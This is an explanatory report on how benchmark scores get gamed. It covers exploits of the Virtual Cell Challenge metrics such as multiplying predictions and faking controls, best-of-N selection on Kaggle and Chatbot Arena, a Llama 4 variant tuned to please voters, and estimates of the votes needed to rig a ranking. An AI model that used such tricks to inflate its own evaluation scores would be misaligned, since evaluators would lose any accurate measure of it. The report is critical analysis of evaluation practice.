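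(x − b)/(1 − b) for DES and PDS, and (b − x)/b for MAE.

A perfect entry therefore got 1 on each metric and the baseline got 0. The software replaced negative scores with 0 and averaged the three scores. Entrants usually quoted the average out of 100.

Replacing negative scores with 0 removed the penalty for large errors. The baseline was very hard to beat on MAE because much of the variation in RNA counts is noise, and an average is a safe guess when the data are noisy. Almost every entry did worse than the baseline and got 0 for MAE. An entrant who was already slightly worse could make the error a hundred times larger without lowering the MAE score.

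Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PRiMeFlow*, print the results of the three leading teams on the public leaderboard. The last two columns below apply the formula to those results, first with the floor at zero and then without it:

| Team | DES | PDS | MAE | Score | Score without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x.Compass | 0.344 | 0.852 | 4.215 | 32 | about −5,100 |
| Outlier | 0.378 | 0.832 | 4.218 | 32 | about −5,100 |
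| WIND | 0.333 | 0.822 | 0.605 | 30 | about −680 |
| Baseline | 0.106 | 0.514 | 0.027 | 0 | 0 |

PDS accounted for about 70% of each team's score, partly because its baseline was much higher than that of DES. A raw gain of 0.01 therefore added 0.69 points in PDS but only 0.37 in DES.

The final ranking had the same problem. nathanlapierre731428, who finished 38th, reports in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that the winner's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline's and was still the lowest in the top ten. Without the floor, all of the top 50 would have had negative scores. The entrant calls the floor the organisers' biggest mistake and thinks removing it would have created an interesting trade-off between caution and boldness.

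But removing the floor without other changes would probably have caused the opposite problem. An entry with twice the baseline's MAE would have lost a full point on that metric, about as much as the leading teams gained from DES and PDS together. The safest strategy would have been to stay very close to the baseline, and entrants would have had little reason to predict anything specific about each gene.

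### Why multiplying a prediction raised its score

Entrants did more than tolerate large errors. They made their errors larger on purpose, because this raised their PDS.

Suppose that cells had only two genes whose activity could change. Turning down gene A raises the activity of both by 3, so its true effect is (3, 3). Turning down gene B has a weaker effect, (0.5, −0.5). A model predicts (0.5, 0.5) for gene A, which is the right pattern but far too small. Its L1 distance from A's true effect is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, and its distance from B's is 0 + 1 = 1, so the software matches it to the wrong gene. The entrant can fix this by multiplying the prediction:

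| Multiplied by | Prediction | Distance from A | Distance from B | Closest to A? | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 1 | No | 2.5 |
| 6 | (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | Yes | 0 |
| 100 | (50, 50) | 94 | 100 | Yes | 47 |

Multiplying by 6 makes the prediction perfect, but multiplying by any number above 3 gives the right match. An entrant who doesn't know the true size of the effect will therefore lose PDS only by guessing too low. Because the MAE score is already zero, multiplying by 100 is safer than multiplying by 6.

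Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, show why this works in general. Let p_j be the predicted change in measured gene j, t_j a true change, and c the multiplier. If p_j is not zero and c is large enough, the prediction overshoots the true value, and the difference becomes

|c·p_j − t_j| = c|p_j| − sign(p_j)·t_j,

where the sign is +1 for a predicted increase and −1 for a predicted decrease. Adding up all the genes gives the L1 distance:

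c Σ|p_j| − Σ sign(p_j)·t_j.

The first sum is the same for every true effect that the software compares with the prediction, so only the second sum affects which one is closest. The second sum adds the sizes of the true changes whose direction the prediction gets right and subtracts the sizes of those it gets wrong. In the example, it is 3 + 3 = 6 for gene A and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for gene B, so A stays exactly 6 closer however large the multiplier gets. The sizes of the predicted changes no longer affect the ranking, but the sizes of the true changes still do.

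Ordinary straight-line distance, called L2, behaves similarly. The squared distance is

c²‖p‖² + ‖t‖² − 2c(p·t),

where ‖p‖ is the length of p and p·t is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The first term is again the same for every candidate. As c grows, the last term outweighs ‖t‖², so the closest match is the true effect with the largest p·t. This depends on how well the prediction lines up with each true effect, and on how strong that effect is. With thousands of genes, a prediction is often almost at right angles to most of the wrong answers, so even a modest resemblance to the right one can be enough.

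Liu and colleagues also tested the effect on real data. They used changes that other researchers had measured in K562, a line of leukaemia cells, as their predictions for the stem cells. The two datasets shared 115 suppressed genes and 7,581 measured genes. With L1 or L2 distance, the PDS was barely above 0.5, so the K562 data seemed almost useless. With cosine similarity, which does not depend on the overall size of the predicted changes, it was nearly 0.8. When they multiplied the predictions by larger and larger numbers, the L1 and L2 scores rose sharply and then levelled off.

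Giving each prediction the correct size did not help, and the scores stayed close to 0.5, because genes with weak effects are fairly close to every prediction. Suppose a prediction and the true effect both have length L, and their cosine similarity is s. The squared L2 distance between them is 2L²(1 − s), and the squared distance from the prediction to a gene with no effect is L², so the true effect is closer only if s is greater than 0.5. A prediction with the right size but only roughly the right pattern will therefore often match a gene that does very little, and an entrant can score higher by exaggerating the prediction's size.

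### Control cells and cell counts

The DES had a different weakness. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by claudiachu99, found that some genes changed in as many as 100 of the 150 training experiments. Most were already very active in the control cells, so an entrant could get a fair DES by naming the most active genes every time, whichever gene Arc had turned down. According to claudiachu99, most analyses of this kind also require a minimum fold change, which would have reduced the advantage of naming these genes.

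Because entrants supplied their own controls, they could make the software pick out the most active genes. Some teams submitted raw counts for the control cells and log-transformed values for the perturbed cells. The transformation, log1p, replaces a count x with ln(1 + x), which shrinks large numbers much more than small ones. A gene with 100 molecules in both groups would appear to fall from 100 to 4.6, a 22-fold drop. A gene with one molecule would go from 1 to 0.69, a drop of less than a third. Nearly every gene seems to change, so the software keeps those with the largest fold changes, which are the most active genes.

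Arc blocked entries that mixed the two formats, but claudiachu99 found that an entry could get the same result by setting all the control values close to zero and submitting the average real control cell as the prediction for every suppressed gene. Every measured gene then seems to rise in proportion to its normal activity. The perturbed cells look reasonable, so the entry passes the format check and its MAE stays at about the baseline level.

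The other clues were two numbers that Arc supplied for each test gene, the number of cells measured and the median number of RNA molecules per cell. Turning down an essential gene can kill cells or make them less productive, so these numbers give some indication of how strong the effect was. claudiachu99 used them to find the most similar training experiment and copied its cells. The gain came mostly from identifying genes whose suppression had no effect. A second method used the counts to predict how many genes had changed, then altered that many of the most active genes.

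These were the results, with the score out of 100:

| Method | Data | DES | PDS | MAE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy cells with similar counts, before Arc corrected PDS | Validation | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.036 | 9.4 |
| The same entry after the correction | Validation | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.036 | 5.8 |
| Alter the most active genes | Validation | 0.239 | 0.519 | 0.157 | 5.3 |
| Set the controls near zero | Training only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 10.19 |

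The near-zero controls never had a leaderboard score, because final submissions had already begun when claudiachu99 thought of them. The 10.19 comes from data with known answers, so it can't be compared directly with the other scores. But the trick used only the control cells and was not fitted to those answers, so it should have worked similarly on other genes in the same kind of cell.

A DES of 0.32 was also closer to the maximum than it looks. nathanlapierre731428 split the real cells for each suppressed gene into two halves, scored one half against the other, and got a DES of only about 0.39. Many of the genes counted as changed were barely active, so a stray molecule or two could make them appear to change. In *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, giovannipalla calls a similar comparison, which resamples cells from the same experiment, a useful upper bound on model performance.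 Each half had fewer cells than the full experiment, so the true limit may have been somewhat higher than 0.39. Even so, an entry that made the same prediction for every gene reached about four-fifths of the real cells' score.

Using cell counts is harder to classify as gaming. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes the approach of the company's team, which finished 15th under the name Mean Predictors. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) adds that the number of cells was a key contributor to the team's performance. It treats the counts as a source of bias that models should correct, since a statistical test finds more changes when it has more cells. Using the counts is a sensible way to predict the results of an experiment that has already taken place. However, researchers who want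 a model to replace an experiment will not know how many cells would have survived it, so the advantage gained from the counts would be lost in the use Arc had in mind.

Matching genes by name also scored surprisingly well. Harlan Stevens, claudiachu99's teammate, replaced each test gene with the most similarly named training gene, such as ZNF204 for ZNF108. About half the genes had a plausible match, and Stevens used control cells for the rest. The entry scored 4.78, compared with 4.46 for matching by known biological function and 3.40 for matching by embeddings designed to represent genes. Related genes often have similar names, so the result may reflect some biology. Stevens suggests that the other two methods did worse because they forced a match for every gene. All three scores date from before Arc corrected the PDS.

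### What did Arc change during the contest?

The correction came at the start of October 2025. lcmchris explains that the code had used absolute values in the wrong place, so the PDS reflected the size of the changes but not whether they were increases or decreases. The fix alone cut the overall score of claudiachu99's copied cells by more than a third.

Within days, the organisers defended the floor as a deliberate choice. In a message that lcmchris quotes, they reasoned that a model that does badly on one metric "may still outperform on other metrics". They accepted that some leading models were doing badly on MAE but hoped someone would find a way to improve it. Few entrants did, and lcmchris concludes that PDS decided almost the whole contest.

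The mixed formats became a public controversy in mid-October. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that entrants on the contest's Discord forum had multiplied their scores by increasing the variance of their predictions or applying log1p. In some cases, transformed random data scored higher than the leading models. The Arc Institute then updated *cell-eval*, its public scoring software, to reject entries whose control and perturbed cells were in different formats. This blocked the easiest version of the trick, but entrants could still supply the control cells.

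Arc left the floor and the scoring formula in place because it thought a drastic change partway through would be unfair to entrants. It announced a separate award, the Generalist Prize, with four more metrics and no floor. Teams that had built their entries around the original formula could continue, and those with more balanced models could compete for the new prize.

### What the winners did

The winners probably did not rely on tricks alone. BioMap Research won the $100,000 first prize with a model that combined a neural network trained on single-cell data with embeddings of proteins and selected public Perturb-seq results. The team found that neural networks did not consistently beat simple statistics on DES and MAE, so it gave its model two of those statistics as inputs: how often each gene had changed in the training data, and how active the gene usually was. claudiachu99 exploited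 the same regularity, but BioMap's model also used information about the suppressed gene.

BioMap trained its winning model directly on a combination of PDS, DES and a small amount of MAE. For each suppressed gene, it predicted one average profile, without simulating differences between individual cells, and repeated that profile several times because the DES calculation needed more than one cell.

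Xi Peng's team at Sichuan University won the $50,000 second prize with an entry it openly designed around the scoring formula. The team worked out that PDS counted about twice as much as DES, which roughly matches the formula. Its model was a fairly simple network that predicted averages from three inputs: the control cells, a protein embedding for the suppressed gene and indicators of the RNA molecule count.

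Liu and colleagues, competing as Outlier, won the $25,000 third prize. Their method averaged the effects of the same gene in other cell lines, giving more weight to more similar lines, then predicted which genes would change significantly in the stem cells. Finally, they multiplied the predictions to raise the PDS, using the training data to choose the multiplier.

Simple models did well further down the rankings too. pablormier's *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* describes a lightweight model that trained in minutes. The method that finished 38th used a standard form of regression. It predicted that if suppressing two genes had similar effects in other kinds of cell, it would also have similar effects in the stem cells. Its creator had first tried many deep learning methods and found that none did better.

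Arc measured about 300,000 cells, but Turbine suggests that those sharing a suppressed gene were so alike that the dataset contained only about 300 separate pieces of information, one per gene. PDS and MAE also used only averages across cells, so a complex model would have gained very little on them by learning how individual cells vary.

### What did the Generalist Prize reward?

For the Generalist Prize, Arc took the 50 final entries with the highest scores on the original metrics and ranked them separately on seven. The prize went to the best average rank. The four new metrics were:

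- the correlation between the predicted and real changes (Pearson);
- the correlation between their rank orders, from the largest increase to the largest decrease (Spearman, fold change);
- how well the entry separated genes that changed from genes that did not (AUPRC);
- whether it ranked the sizes of the effects correctly (Spearman, effect size).

Altos Labs, a biotechnology company that studies ageing, won the $100,000 prize. Yan and colleagues, who built its model, trained it on about seven million cells and then adapted it to the stem cells and test genes. Unlike BioMap's entry, it generated varied individual cells. Their results for the final 100 genes show how it compared with the next three teams:

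| Metric | Altos Labs | xBio | Mean Predictors | Shippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 0.228 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.354 |
| PDS | 0.747 | 0.811 | 0.741 | 0.699 |
| MAE (lower is better) | 0.086 | 0.770 | 6.723 | 0.231 |
| Spearman, effect size | 0.473 | 0.564 | 0.294 | 0.000 |
| Spearman, fold change | 0.396 | 0.087 | 0.213 | 0.227 |
| AUPRC | 0.266 | 0.252 | 0.582 | 0.576 |
| Pearson | 0.203 | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.123 |

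Altos had the best result of the four on only two metrics, but it avoided very bad results on most of the others. Its MAE was by far the lowest, although still about three times the baseline lcmchris gives.

Even this model exaggerated its predictions. Yan and colleagues used guidance, a setting that pushes generated cells further towards what is distinctive about a given condition, and set it at 20 for perturbed cells and 5 for controls. They chose these values because the difference raised the PDS in tests on their own held-out data. On another dataset, they found that increasing guidance from 1 to 5 generally made the simulated cells less like the real ones. The exaggeration was much milder than multiplying every prediction by a large number, but it was also chosen because it raised the score.

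Averaging ranks also limited the penalty for a bad MAE, much as the floor had. Mean Predictors finished third even though its MAE was about 250 times the baseline. With 50 entries and seven metrics, coming last on one metric instead of first worsens the average rank by only seven places, however bad the result is. Unlike the main ranking, the prize gave teams some reason to reduce their errors, but they could still offset a very large error with good ranks on other metrics.

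One of the new metrics, AUPRC, had its own loophole. It is the area under a curve that plots an entry's precision (the share of its chosen genes that really changed) against the share of all changed genes it finds. An entry built from averages may produce only one point on this curve, so the software fills in the rest. According to Turbine, the usual method would draw a flat line back from that point, but Arc's drew a line rising to perfect precision. If an entry finds half the changed genes with a precision of 0.4, the flat line gives an area of 0.20 and the rising line gives 0.35. Turbine's team had predicted averages and scored 0.582, more than twice as much as Altos or xBio. It discovered the problem only afterwards, when it looked at plots of the results.

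### Was it gaming?

According to gmdbioinformatics, the October scores amounted to a collapse of the leaderboard and exposed basic flaws in how researchers evaluate such models. If random numbers can beat the best entries after a simple transformation, the ranking is weak evidence of who can predict cell behavior. Some of the leading entrants seemed to agree, since they named their models "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion". pablormier says the metrics' limitations made it difficult to assess models reliably.

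Liu and colleagues argue that scaling follows from the geometry of distances that combine size and direction, and deny that it is an artefact of "hacking" the metric. As the third-placed team, they had an obvious interest in saying so, but their mathematics supports part of the argument. If a prediction points in a random direction, multiplying it leaves the PDS at about 0.5. Scaling therefore cannot create information about a gene, only stop the distance formula from hiding information that the prediction already contains. The K562 data did resemble the stem cell data, but the unscaled PDS failed to show it.

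They also have a good reason not to care much about size. When they processed the contest's training data in two common ways, starting from the same raw counts, the patterns of change were very similar but their overall sizes differed substantially. So an error in size may partly reflect how a laboratory prepared its data.

Yet the same paper says that scaling can "artificially inflate the score", and it recommends two metrics that would prevent this: cosine similarity, or the L1 or L2 distance measured after rescaling each prediction to the correct overall size. The second would be much harder to do well on, as the K562 results show.

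Whether scaling counts as gaming therefore depends on the task. If the aim was to predict which genes go up and which go down, scaled entries contained useful predictions and would keep most of their advantage under cosine similarity. But Arc had asked for simulated cells that could replace an experiment, and an entry with 150 times the baseline error does not provide them. Scaling is at least easy to reverse, because anyone who knows the multiplier can divide by it. An entry with near-zero controls can't be corrected in a similar way, because it never contained a prediction about a particular gene.

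Arc argues that knowing how the metrics worked was not enough, and that teams still needed real biological signal "to succeed on DES" and reach the top of the leaderboard. The second half of this claim holds up well. The no-prediction trick scored about 10, while the leading public entries scored about 32, and most of that difference came from a PDS above 0.8. None of the reported tricks came close to that PDS without information about the individual genes. After the results, claudiachu99 judged that the winning methods all relied on some biology but did not try to get the size of the effects right.

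A high DES is poor evidence that a team captured biological signal. An entry with no information about the suppressed gene reached 0.32 on the training data, and the four teams that led the Generalist ranking scored between 0.228 and 0.354 on the final test. These numbers are not strictly comparable because the test used different genes. The PDS is better evidence, although it attracted most of the criticism.

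PDS is still an imperfect test, even for real cells. *Score Distributions, Not Cells* (2026) proposes a trained score, CDS. In real cells, CDS identifies which gene was suppressed more reliably than PDS does, including on the contest's full dataset. But CDS can recognise only genes that were suppressed in its training data, and the paper leaves scoring simulated cells to later work.

Turbine considers Arc's metrics less flawed than critics suggested, and a reasonable first attempt given that nobody had agreed what a simulated cell was for. Someone who wants to know which genes change needs a different metric from someone who wants to know by how much. Arc accepted part of the criticism. When it announced the next round, it wrote that a narrow scoring function "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology", and its 2026 software, *cell_eval2*, calculates the PDS with cosine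 similarity.

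## What can repeated attempts and voters' tastes buy on a public ranking?

An entrant who has found no flaw in the metric can still raise their score by trying many times. In best-of-N selection, a developer tests N versions of a model and keeps only the one with the highest score. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the versions' true score, so the chosen version will look about 15 points better than it is.

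The gain grows slowly with the number of versions, and shrinks if each version is measured on more data:

| Equally good versions | Expected gain if the standard error is 10 | Expected gain if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 16 |

If the organiser discards the old measurement and tests the chosen version again on fresh data, the gain disappears, because the new error is as likely to be negative as positive. If the organiser instead averages equal amounts of old and new data, half the gain remains.

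In practice, the versions usually differ in quality too. If their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 10, the highest-scoring of ten versions will score about 22 points above average, and about 11 of those points will remain on fresh data. Testing on fresh data can't show whether the remaining points come from a better model or from one that happens to exploit the metric better.

### Overfitting to Kaggle's public leaderboards

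Kaggle's private leaderboard provides a fresh measurement of this kind. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports on one team in a contest to find signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in collision data. The team led the public leaderboard after adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, but finished eighth on the private one.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Among contests scored on accuracy, the share of items a program labels correctly, they looked most closely at the four with the most submissions. One of these drew more than 35,000 submissions, yet private scores kept rising along with public ones. Even among the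 top 10% of entries, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores differed by about one percentage point.

They also calculated how often chance alone would produce gaps as large as the real ones if each entry's errors fell randomly into the public and private data. Large gaps were more common than that, especially among the top entries. So some overfitting probably occurred, but on a big test set even a trivial amount is statistically detectable.

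Of the 34 contests scored on accuracy, five had unusually large average gaps between public and private scores. Roelofs and colleagues traced most of these gaps to tiny test sets, or to public and private data that differed in kind. One contest used brain recordings from only seven people, and another had just 90 public examples.

Luck adds less to the best score when the test set is larger. If a program is right 90% of the time, its score on 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good programs would gain about one point. On 90 examples it would gain about ten. Real submissions resemble each other, which reduces the gain further. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

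An earlier experiment fits their result. *The Ladder* recalculated the rankings of a Kaggle photo-quality contest with 1,785 submissions, using a leaderboard designed to resist overfitting, and found that they hardly changed.

This is reassuring for classification contests, but much less so for generative ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores computed with the same formula, so their method would miss a trick that exploits the formula, such as submitting the same string for every item, as one team did in the prompt-recovery contest.

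Generative contests can also have small test sets. The public leaderboard of the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, for example, covered only 50 suppressed genes. Every contest that Roelofs and colleagues studied had known correct labels, and they left open whether their result holds even for regression, where entrants predict numbers instead of categories.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

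Visitors to Arena (called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, until early 2026) compare two models without knowing which ones they are, and vote for one or declare a tie. Arena reports more than 82 million votes.

The site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used in sport. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

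A model with a 10-point lead over another wins 51.4% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. The software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong model therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models can be compared through shared opponents even if they were never paired.

Ratings based on few votes are imprecise. By this formula, the rating of a model that wins half its battles has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. A developer who can test many versions and publish only the highest-rated one can therefore get a higher rating by luck.

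### Private tests before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how much developers used this opportunity. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site. The team collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies had made the anonymous models. Meta had 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images.

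The paper calls this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. But it also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow multiple versions, so the existing wording was evidently unclear on this.

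LMArena added that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that it did not turn Cohere away, but it does not show that smaller developers knew they could ask for private tests. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories, and Cohere had run none before its researchers began investigating.

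The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. The paper reports incompatible simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 from twenty. If the versions were equally good, the first gain would require a standard error of 65 points and the second 27. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft. LMArena objected that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and had nothing to do with real Arena data.

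LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone should produce a similar gain of about 14 points, or 2.25 standard errors of about 6 points each. LMArena argued that this bias fades as new votes arrive, and that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model.

Cohere's researchers also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable with measurements this imprecise. But best-of-N selection keeps whichever score was luckiest, so the reply doesn't answer the objection.

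The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The difference is a little more than twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred one version, although luck may have widened the gap.

LMArena's reply refutes the claim of 100 points but not the existence of the bias, and 11 points can matter on a crowded ranking. In the first week of September 2026, the top three models were rated 1507, 1505 and 1504, and all of the top ten were above 1492, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. The range reflects the uncertainty in the votes, but a margin of error calculated in the usual way for one model does not account for its developer having picked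 it from 50.

### Who gets the Arena's data, and what is it worth?

Developers also receive prompts from the battles their models take part in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated from records of about two million battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download had received a combined 29.7%. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka.

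LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% the paper had claimed. The paper's figure, 8.9% in its later version, covers only models it classes as fully open-source. Adding the other downloadable models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience. So access is unequal, even if nobody intended to favour particular companies.

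Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate what such data are worth, the researchers trained the same model, with 7 billion parameters, on three mixtures of equal size. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave each one MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam:

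| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the exam score fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the improvement was specific to the Arena.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't support any claim about human votes. The objection is fair because the experiment collected no human votes, although ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with the Arena's. The Arena examples may also simply have been better training material for open-ended conversation, which a multiple-choice exam would not reveal. A large company that already has millions of conversations from its own chatbot would probably gain less from the data than this small model did. The experiment still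 makes it likely that the data help, but nobody has measured how much they help on the Arena itself.

The paper's final complaint was about retired models. It found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating that reflects old prompts, while its former rivals face new ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of all four. The researchers invented the win rates, with one model beating another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on a second, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on the real site. LMArena accepted the criticism and agreed to mark retired models clearly.

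### The Llama 4 version made for voters

A case from April 2025 challenges LMArena's claim that large gains require a better model. Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which differed from the Llama 4 model that people could download. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. According to Skila AI, a technology site, the customised model ranked second, with a rating of 1417, while the downloadable one ranked 32nd.

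Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* summarises the interview.

More votes would not have removed this advantage, because voters preferred the customised model's answers. If the Arena's only purpose was to find out which answers people like, the entry did well. But most readers of a ranking want to know how good the model they can use is, and for them the score was misleading. Voters liked the customised version partly because of its style.

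### How length, formatting and tone affect votes

*Does style matter?* (August 2024), by LMSYS, the research group that originally ran the site, measures the effect of style by adding four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The value for each feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their total. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gets a length value of 0.02, and one of 40 against 20 gets 0.33, so the same 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer.

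If z is this value after rescaling, the probability that A wins becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(b_A − b_B + γz)),

where b_A and b_B are the models' strengths and γ is the effect of style. The software estimates all of them together from the votes. Each model's strength is then an estimate of how it would do against a rival that wrote in the same style.

Length had the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, while lists, headings and bold text each had an effect of about 0.03 or less. If the rescaling divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 43 rating points, far more than the gain LMArena estimated from 50 private tests.

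The correction changed several positions in the ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Formatting seems to matter more when the calculation leaves out answer length. The effect of lists, for example, rises from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers presumably tend to contain more lists, so the higher figure for lists includes some of the effect of length.

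The same problem affects the correction as a whole. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The correction would then attribute part of the better content to style, and penalise a model for giving a good explanation. To separate the effects of style and content, LMSYS proposed randomised trials that would change an answer's style while keeping its content the same.

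A later analysis by Arena also considered emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to classify the tone of each answer from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. When Arena corrected for tone, emojis and formatting, the experimental Llama 4 model and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

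This supports the view that Meta's customised model ranked where it did partly because of its friendly tone. It is weaker evidence than a trial would give, because friendly answers may also have been better. It also shows how a developer could stay ahead of corrections to the ranking formula. Once the formula corrects for length, a model can still gain from cheerful answers until tone is corrected for too.

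Arena began converting 10% of ordinary chats into battles between two models in March 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena accounted for both effects when it began counting these votes in May.

### How many votes would it take to rig a ranking?

A developer or an enthusiastic supporter could also vote dishonestly. Under the rating formula, a model that wins half its battles would gain roughly five points from extra wins equal to about 1.5% of its existing votes.

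| Honest votes so far | Extra wins for 5 points | Extra wins for 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 45 |
| 3,000 | 44 | 135 |
| 27,000 | 394 | 1,217 |

The model that led the ranking in September 2026 had 27,189 votes, and almost all of the top ten were within 15 points of each other. If every dishonest vote counts in full and the opponents are of average strength, a few hundred to about a thousand dishonest votes could therefore affect the order near the top, and far fewer would be enough for a newly listed model.

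Casting the votes is harder than the totals suggest, because visitors can't choose which models they see in a battle. If a model appears in 3% of battles, someone would need about 13,000 battles to vote for it 400 times. Voting against its close rivals would also help, which would reduce the number of battles needed. The site also hides the models' names until after the vote, so the voter has to recognise a model from its answer.

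Arena has added several filters. Since at least July 2025 it has discarded conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity; these made up less than 4% of votes. It also caps the number of votes it keeps on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of the total. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Arena describes this last one as a way to remove arbitrary votes, but it should also catch crude attempts at rigging. Rigged votes carefully made to resemble honest ones would be harder to find, particularly if they came from many people.

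### The Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena's current policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, still sets no fixed limit on how many versions a developer can test privately. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* states that all developers may test several versions before release, as far as the system allows. An unreleased model appears under an anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes or its developer withdraws it. Arena then privately sends the developer the results and conversation data to help improve the model. The public ranking includes only models that are publicly available or about to be, so scores for abandoned versions stay private.

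Once a model is public, its developer can no longer stop the test, and Arena publishes the score when testing is complete. If a company wants a score before release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and make that model available within two weeks. Arena removes the entry if the two turn out to differ. This rule directly addresses what happened with Llama 4, but a company could still comply with it by releasing the same model it tested, even if that model was designed to please voters.

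Scores that include votes from a private test carry the label "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, which implies that the old votes still count. Suppose a developer gained 11 points by luck from a private test with 3,000 votes. If the old and new votes were pooled, about 7 of those points would remain after 2,000 new votes, and about one after 27,000. The bias does fade, as LMArena said, but most of it is still there in a model's first few weeks, when the model gets the most publicity.

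Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and guarantees that at least one model in every battle is public. It has not adopted the paper's main recommendation, to publish every private score permanently. Under that rule, readers could see that a company had tried 27 versions and judge its best score accordingly.

The company also has a growing commercial interest in the developers it ranks. It has sold evaluation services to them and to other businesses since September 2025, and its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October. Losing a large customer would hurt the company, but so would losing the public's trust in its ranking, because that trust makes the service worth buying.

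### AI agents as entrants

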